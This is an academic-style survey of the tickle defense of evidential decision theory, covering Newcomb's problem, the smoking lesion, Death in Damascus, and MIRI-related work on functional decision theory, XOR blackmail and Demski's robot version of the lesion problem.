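Another invented example shows how this removes the stall. The agent starts evenly divided with a gap of 0.8, and the gap halves at each stage. For the first nine stages, one box looks better and p falls. After the tenth halving the gap is about 0.0008, and taking both boxes looks better by roughly $220. From then on p rises until she is certain that she will take both. In Skyrms's model she would have stopped at the tie, because the gap could shrink only if p moved, but here the gap shrinks even when p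 does not move.

In Skyrms's model, an agent who finds the two acts equally good has nothing more to learn, so she has no reason to go on thinking. Huttegger replies that as long as her act is correlated with the million, there may be something left to find out that bears on her decision. Even if she did stop, the slightest further weakening of the correlation would make taking both boxes look better and start her deliberating again. Huttegger's reply seems right for an ideal agent, for whom thinking takes no time or effort. A real agent might reasonably stop when the acts' expected values are within a few dollars of each other, although with a million dollars at stake she has good reason to make sure.

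The result can hold even if some correlation remains. Khan's general condition for a tie is that the gap equals the value of the transparent box divided by the value of the million. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, a gap of 0.1 would be small enough. She also takes both boxes regardless of what she finally believes about the opaque box. In the simplest version of the model, she ends up thinking it is as likely to be full as empty, while in another version Huttegger has her end up certain that it is empty.

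### What the agent has to believe about herself

Huttegger does not think that deliberation always removes the correlation. An agent may keep going over the same considerations without learning anything. She may also believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by thinking. In that case some correlation will remain however long she deliberates, and with the usual payoffs a very small one is enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. If, when she finishes deliberating, the million is still 0.002 more probable given that she takes one box than given that she takes both, EDT favors one box by $1,000.

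Huttegger's conclusion therefore covers only agents who act with integrity, by which he means that only their beliefs, utilities and decision rule influence their choices. Frank Ramsey held the stronger view that an agent's present choice is never evidence about the past for the agent herself, though it may be for other people. If Ramsey was right, every follower of EDT should take both boxes. Huttegger claims only that integrity is enough for this, and says that in the remaining conflicts the agent does not expect to be fully effective.

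Alice's chancy deliberation makes it hard to say whether she has integrity in Huttegger's sense. No lesion or outside influence interferes with her choice. She weighs her reasons by a rule she accepts, and chance affects only the result of the weighing. If she has integrity, then integrity does not guarantee that her act stops being informative before she decides. If she lacks it, so do many ordinary people, because they cannot predict how they will make close decisions. Either way, Huttegger's result covers fewer agents than the word "integrity" suggests.

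Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that the correlation between act and prediction persists throughout deliberation. He requires that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including private knowledge such as an initial inclination toward one box, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given either act. An agent whose metatickle removed the correlation would therefore not be facing Newcomb's problem in his sense. Neal still thinks that she should take both boxes in any version that people could stage with present technology, but he relies on CDT to reach that conclusion. His condition is reasonable if the aim is to make the two theories disagree, but it does not refute Eells's claim that a rational agent who knew her own mind would not satisfy it.

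### Problems without a dominant act

Newcomb's problem is also an easy case for Eells in one respect. Taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there, so once the correlation is gone, the agent's choice does not depend on how likely they think the million is. In other problems, the choice depends heavily on how likely the agent thinks each possible state is.

Sobel's Popcorn Problem, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, is about a person in a theater who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the word "POPCORN!!!" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, whenever popcorn is available, and that he is suggestible enough to go and buy some if and only if the signal prompts him. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn. EDT recommends going, so he comes to expect that he will go, and he becomes nearly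 sure that there is popcorn whether he goes or not. The correlation between going and there being popcorn has then faded, as Eells said it would, but EDT still recommends going. A follower of CDT starts out nearly sure that there is no popcorn, so she stays in her seat.

Eells denied that this was a genuine counterexample. An evidentialist can reply that the man knows why he is inclined to go. His inclination came from a calculation about news, which he could have made with or without a signal, so he should not treat it as a sign that the word has flashed. This reply repeats the tickle defense, and it is a good answer if he can tell a calculated inclination from a prompted one. But an evidentialist who gives it must abandon the claim that repeated calculation is enough, because the man also has to know where his inclinations come from.

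Khan tested Huttegger's model on another problem without a dominant act, called Death in Damascus. Death tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting where people will be, has already written down one of the two cities. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Under plain EDT, she should stay, since Death will probably find her either way and staying avoids that loss. Under CDT, each choice looks worse than the other once she is confident of making it. Some causal theorists recommend that she flee with a probability a little under one half.

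Khan assumed that Tereza's probabilities that Death is in Aleppo, given that she stays and given that she flees, move toward each other at the same rate and meet at their average. She then stays if their initial values add up to more than 0.9 and flees if they add up to less. For example, if Death finds 99% of people whichever city they choose, the initial probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. They meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. If Death finds 99% of those who stay but only 80% of those who flee, they meet at 0.405, and she flees.

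In Newcomb's problem, the agent's preference depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and deliberation shrinks that difference until taking both boxes looks better. In Tereza's case, her preference depends on their sum, which stays the same as the probabilities converge. To reach the mixture that the causal theorists recommend, she would have to begin at exactly the right point, or her choice and her conditional probabilities would have to change at speeds that happened to bring her there. Khan calls agreement reached in this way "forced".

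## The tickle defense in MIRI's papers and for agents that know their own code

MIRI's researchers took up decision theory to specify how a highly capable AI system should choose. In their papers, they argue for smoking in the lesion case and for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends. A defense that makes EDT recommend both smoking and taking two boxes therefore supports only the first of these conclusions.

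In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) tried the defense on a case where the symptomatic act is beneficial. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclines them to chew gum. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it. Plain EDT still advises against gum, because most chewers have the gene. Yudkowsky accepts the simple tickle as an answer. Once the agent notices that she wants gum, chewing it is no further evidence that she has the gene, so only the benefit counts. He adds that EDT with this simple tickle seems to take one box in Newcomb's problem, presumably because the agent has no comparable feeling to notice in that case.

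Yudkowsky objects to the metatickle, his term for the repeated recalculation in Eells's 1984 model. He complains that nothing guarantees the procedure will stop, and that Eells took it to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The first complaint is fair to that model but has less force against the 1982 argument, which does not depend on repeated recalculation. The second will persuade only people who already favor taking one box. Yudkowsky considers applying the tickle defense to the chewing-gum problem and not to Newcomb's problem, but he recognizes that this would need a justification.

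### Functional decision theory and the lesion

Functional decision theory (FDT) was meant to provide one. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer to a sum while the other's answer to the same sum stays the same. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, FDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so FDT treats her chance of cancer as fixed and recommends smoking.

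Working out the smoking result required specifying what the agent knows about herself. In the model, an agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and one without it values smoking at −$1. The agent acts on one of these preferences but cannot tell which. If her probability of having the lesion is p, FDT favors smoking by p × $1,000.

Eells complained in 1984 that the smoking lesion problem, once fully described, requires people to choose while uncertain about their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and add a second objection in EDT's defense. If everyone in the population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. The statistics they gave their evidential agent would then be false. For the statistics to be true, she would have to live, without knowing it, among people who use a different decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to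 abandon the case. The entry *Smoking Lesion* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, calls it "needlessly confusing" and refers readers to a problem about toxoplasmosis that it describes as equivalent. If the two are equivalent, the tickle defense should apply to the toxoplasmosis problem too.

### Paying for good news

The replacement that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer came from a post on the same forum, Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014). Fallenstein begins by conceding that the tickle defense works for machines. An AI would know its own utility function, including whether it valued "smoking", and would act correctly after taking this into account. Fallenstein and Nate Soares therefore looked for a case where an EDT agent would act wrongly despite this knowledge.

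Suppose an AI that trades stocks and follows EDT estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has the AI's source code, and who is known to be honest and good at predicting such systems, finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on request. The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will not pay. The researcher explains all this in the request. Once the AI receives it, paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one, so the AI pays. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) repeats this earlier case as one where Eells's defense does not apply.

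The 2017 version, XOR blackmail, replaces the scandal with termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Agent who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

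A follower of EDT who receives the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. But payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do. They lose an extra $990 on average, and the only other difference is when they receive letters. In the stock-market version, a payer loses $100.2 million on average and a refuser loses $0.6 million.

An agent who follows CDT refuses to pay because paying cannot remove termites. An agent who follows FDT also refuses, but she thinks the letter would not have come if she had been someone who pays. The CDT agent thinks that in that case she would still have received the letter and would still have termites, which would make the predictor wrong.

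The evidential agent would avoid the trap if able to act earlier. In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski pointed out that an AI that knew of the scheme in advance would send the researcher's messages straight to its spam folder. Fallenstein agreed, and compared the AI to a CDT agent that would pay, before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction, for a potion that left it too weak to lift two boxes. In both cases, the decision theory recommends that the agent block an action the same theory would recommend later.

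### Whether self-knowledge can help

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the tickle defense does not help with XOR blackmail "in the slightest", because the evidential agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. This is easy to prove if the predictor cannot make mistakes. The letter is then always true, so for any description T of the agent's mind that leaves both acts possible:

P(termites | pay & letter & T) = 0

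P(termites | refuse & letter & T) = 1

No fact about her beliefs or desires can screen off her act from the termites, since the letter links the two. But the same proof works in Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where the million is in the box exactly when she takes one box, whatever T contains. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the defense leads EDT to take both boxes against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, but they deny that it helps against a blackmailer they have made infallible. They say that substituting a fallible blackmailer is a trivial exercise, but whether the defense would then help depends on what that blackmailer's predictions track.

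Suppose first that the prediction tracks the act itself and is right 90% of the time, however well the agent knows her own mind. Given the letter, her chance of having termites is about 0.1% if she pays and 8.3% if she refuses. Her expected loss is about $2,100 if she pays and about $83,300 if she refuses, so EDT recommends paying. It would recommend the same with any predictor who is right more than about 51.3% of the time.

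Now suppose that the predictor is just as reliable on average but works only from beliefs and desires that the agent also knows. Her act then gives her no further evidence about the prediction. If she is 90% sure from these beliefs and desires that the predictor expected a refusal, her chance of termites is 8.3% whether she pays or not. If she is 90% sure that the predictor expected payment, the chance is about 0.1% either way. Paying costs $1,000 and doesn't lower her chance of termites, so EDT refuses. Eells's defense works here for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem, and XOR blackmail is a counterexample only if the prediction carries information about the act that the agent lacks.

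Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop an evidential agent from paying is to push her probability of paying to zero, so that she cannot consider it. They regard this as indoctrinating her with the right answer. In a footnote on Newcomb's problem, they also describe the metatickle defense as a way of pushing the probability of taking one box to zero. But in the second case above, the defense works even if the agent gives both acts a substantial probability. She can still refuse to pay, because she would learn nothing new about the prediction from either act.

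### An AI that reads its own code

An AI does not fit neatly into either case when the predictor has its source code. If the AI can also read the code, it has all the information the predictor used. But it does not know what the code will output until the code has finished running, and until then its act is evidence about the output and therefore about the prediction. It is in much the same position as Ahmed's Alice, who could know all her inclinations without knowing what they would lead her to do.

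Demski discussed this difficulty in comments on Fallenstein's post, where he first restated the tickle defense in the AI's terms. If EDT recommends paying, the AI can work this out and conclude that the researcher predicted payment. Supposing that it refuses would not change this conclusion, so refusing would not make a scandal more likely, and the AI would refuse. That contradicts the assumption that EDT recommends paying. Demski thought the argument implausible, because an AI that supposes it will refuse would probably also suppose that the argument for paying had failed and that the researcher had foreseen this.

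Demski then considered an AI that takes a different act if it can prove which act it will take. This rule is meant to let EDT compare the acts. A proof that the AI will pay would make it refuse, so if its methods of proof are reliable, no such proof exists, and neither act has probability zero. However, the AI then cannot establish in advance that it will pay, though it knows that the researcher's prediction will be correct. It therefore pays, and Demski concluded that the tickle defense fails because of the rule.

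The rule cannot be the whole explanation. It prevents the AI from proving that it will pay, but the AI can still be 99.9% confident that it will. In Eells's 1984 model, such confidence made the act almost uninformative. Here the act remains informative because the AI is certain that the prediction matches it, so even a very unlikely refusal would indicate a scandal. If the researcher based the prediction only on inclinations that the AI could also observe, the same confidence would be enough for the AI to refuse.

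Leaving room for slips, the earlier way of keeping both probabilities above zero, causes another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take $1 or $100 and is almost certain that she will take $1. She would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disturbed her brain, and then she would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. EDT values taking the $100 at −$900, so she takes the $1 as she expected, and her accurate self-knowledge is part of the reason. A defender of EDT can fairly ask how she became so sure of taking $1, since an agent who began undecided would have seen no connection between the $100 and cosmic rays. But the example shows that knowing what one will do doesn't protect against a bad choice if that knowledge came from a bad policy.

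### Robots that do not know what they want

Demski thought XOR blackmail was the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but he did not think it settled the matter. An agent can use EDT once, at the start, to choose a policy for every situation it might face, and then follow the policy. This is updateless EDT. It compares average losses of $10,990 and $10,000 before any letter arrives and chooses to refuse. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski tried to construct a version of the lesion problem that would defeat even this approach. (To steelman an argument is to put it in its strongest form.)

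The agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other combines those beliefs with a utility function to rank the available acts. The first part has no record of the utility function and no access to the second part's workings, so the robot acts on desires about which it has no reliable beliefs. Fallenstein had treated having a utility function in one's code and knowing what it is as the same thing, but these robots have the first without the second.

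Half the robots love smoking and value it at +10. The other half value it at −1, because of the expense. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots know all this, but none knows which type it is. Each also has a small chance of acting at random, so smoking and not smoking are always possible.

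The example extends the argument about populations of EDT agents. If robots smoked only at random, smoking would not indicate whether a robot was a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked and the others did not, smokers would certainly be destroyed and abstainers would be safe, so smoke-lovers would stop. The population settles between these extremes. A commenter worked out the general solution, in which smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others when the two groups are equal in number. If the others smoke 1% of the time, by accident, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. About 60% of smokers are then smoke-lovers, compared with about half of abstainers, and a smoke-lover values both acts at roughly −50.

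So the correlation shrinks until it is just strong enough to cancel the pleasure of smoking, rather than vanishing as Yudkowsky and Soares supposed it would. The hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers anyway, and nearly all of them have given up smoking for nothing. If they had followed CDT, they would have smoked. Choosing a policy in advance does not help, because a robot has its utility function from the start and can never choose without it.

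These robots don't meet Eells's condition that an agent know her own beliefs and desires, so they are not a counterexample to his argument. They are closer to Lewis's partly rational agents. Demski admits that the design is bad but considers it a realistic extrapolation from the AI systems of the time and a reasonable model of how people can be ignorant of their own values. An engineer could fix the problem by letting the first part read the utility function.

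### A counterexample to CDT

A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argued that the same ignorance can mislead CDT. In this version, robots do not mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter then destroys it, and −90 if it survives, because it becomes terribly ill. Other robots get −100 from smoking in any case, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. The hunter still destroys exactly the smoke-lovers. Smoking is therefore good for every smoke-lover, but a smoke-lover that follows CDT and gives itself an even chance of being one calculates:

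U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

Under EDT, the agent abstains. It reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever choose to smoke, so it will be destroyed if it smokes, and smoking is worth 10.

The commenter traced both failures to an inconsistency in the design. A robot considers the possibility that it does not love smoking, but still values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utility function. If it used the matching utility function for each possibility, every robot would do the same calculation. In Demski's original case, with even chances, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so all the robots would smoke. Smoking would then be no evidence of a robot's type, and EDT and CDT would agree.

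Another commenter defended CDT by retelling the counterexample with people. A magic sword rewards good people who pick it up and torments evil ones, and nobody knows which kind they are. Someone who believes that most people are evil seems wise to leave the sword alone, as CDT recommends. A good person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good. This glow is a tickle that would save CDT from the counterexample, but the commenter pointed out that the problem excludes such information. The defense of CDT is persuasive for a person who can learn nothing from her own choice, but it is weaker for the robots, because their decision to smoke reveals their type, and every robot that followed EDT's advice to smoke would be right to do so.

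Demski wanted a rule that used this information without treating an act as a way to change one's type. He suggested comparing each act with its alternative while holding fixed what the act reveals about the agent. This favors smoking in the original robot case, where smoking is 10 better than abstaining for a robot that is probably a smoke-lover. The rule fails in the commenter's case. A robot that abstains has at most an even chance of being a smoke-lover, so abstaining is at least 40 better for it than smoking, while for a robot that smokes, smoking is only 10 better than abstaining.

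Demski's later attempts led him back to Jeffrey's ratificationism and then to a stronger tickle defense. Suppose an agent that follows EDT knows its own policy exactly, and only a small random element in its behavior remains uncertain. Most of the correlations that make EDT and CDT disagree then disappear. If Newcomb's predictor knows the policy but cannot foresee the random element, the agent takes both boxes. It also will not cooperate with a copy of itself whose random element is different. If the predictor can foresee the random element as well, the act is still evidence about the prediction, and the agent takes one box. XOR blackmail likewise depends on whether the predictor knows something about the act that the agent does not. He acknowledged that the theory had considerable gaps, and he suspected that a lesion that made the agent's hand tremble after the decision would need different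 treatment.

### What remains once the defense is granted

In a later discussion on LessWrong, someone asked whether EDT still makes any mistakes if one accepts the tickle defense. The questioner had looked for a common cause of an agent's decision and something otherwise unrelated to it, and tried a law of physics that affects both how many planets there are and how many people chew gum. The example failed because the law would have to influence gum-chewing through evolution and then through people's impulses, and an agent who knew her own impulses would learn nothing about planets from chewing.

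The questioner described a harder case, in which an agent usually follows her reasoning but sometimes acts on an impulse that overrides it. Her final act could then be correlated with almost anything. The questioner proposed that EDT rank the conclusions she might reach instead of her final acts, as in the reply to Armendt's biased slips. This deals with causes that bypass her deliberation, but not with a blackmailer whose prediction is correlated with her conclusion.

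One reply used a card game instead. A player receives a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it. Her opponent then states a probability that the card is high, and she loses the square of that probability in dollars. If her card is low, she does best to show it, because the opponent will then say zero. But if she always does this, the opponent will know that a hidden card is high and say one, so she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never showed a card, the opponent would say one half and she would lose 25 cents every time. EDT recommends showing the low card, and self-knowledge doesn't change that, since no misleading correlation is involved. CDT recommends the same, because showing the card changes what the opponent believes.
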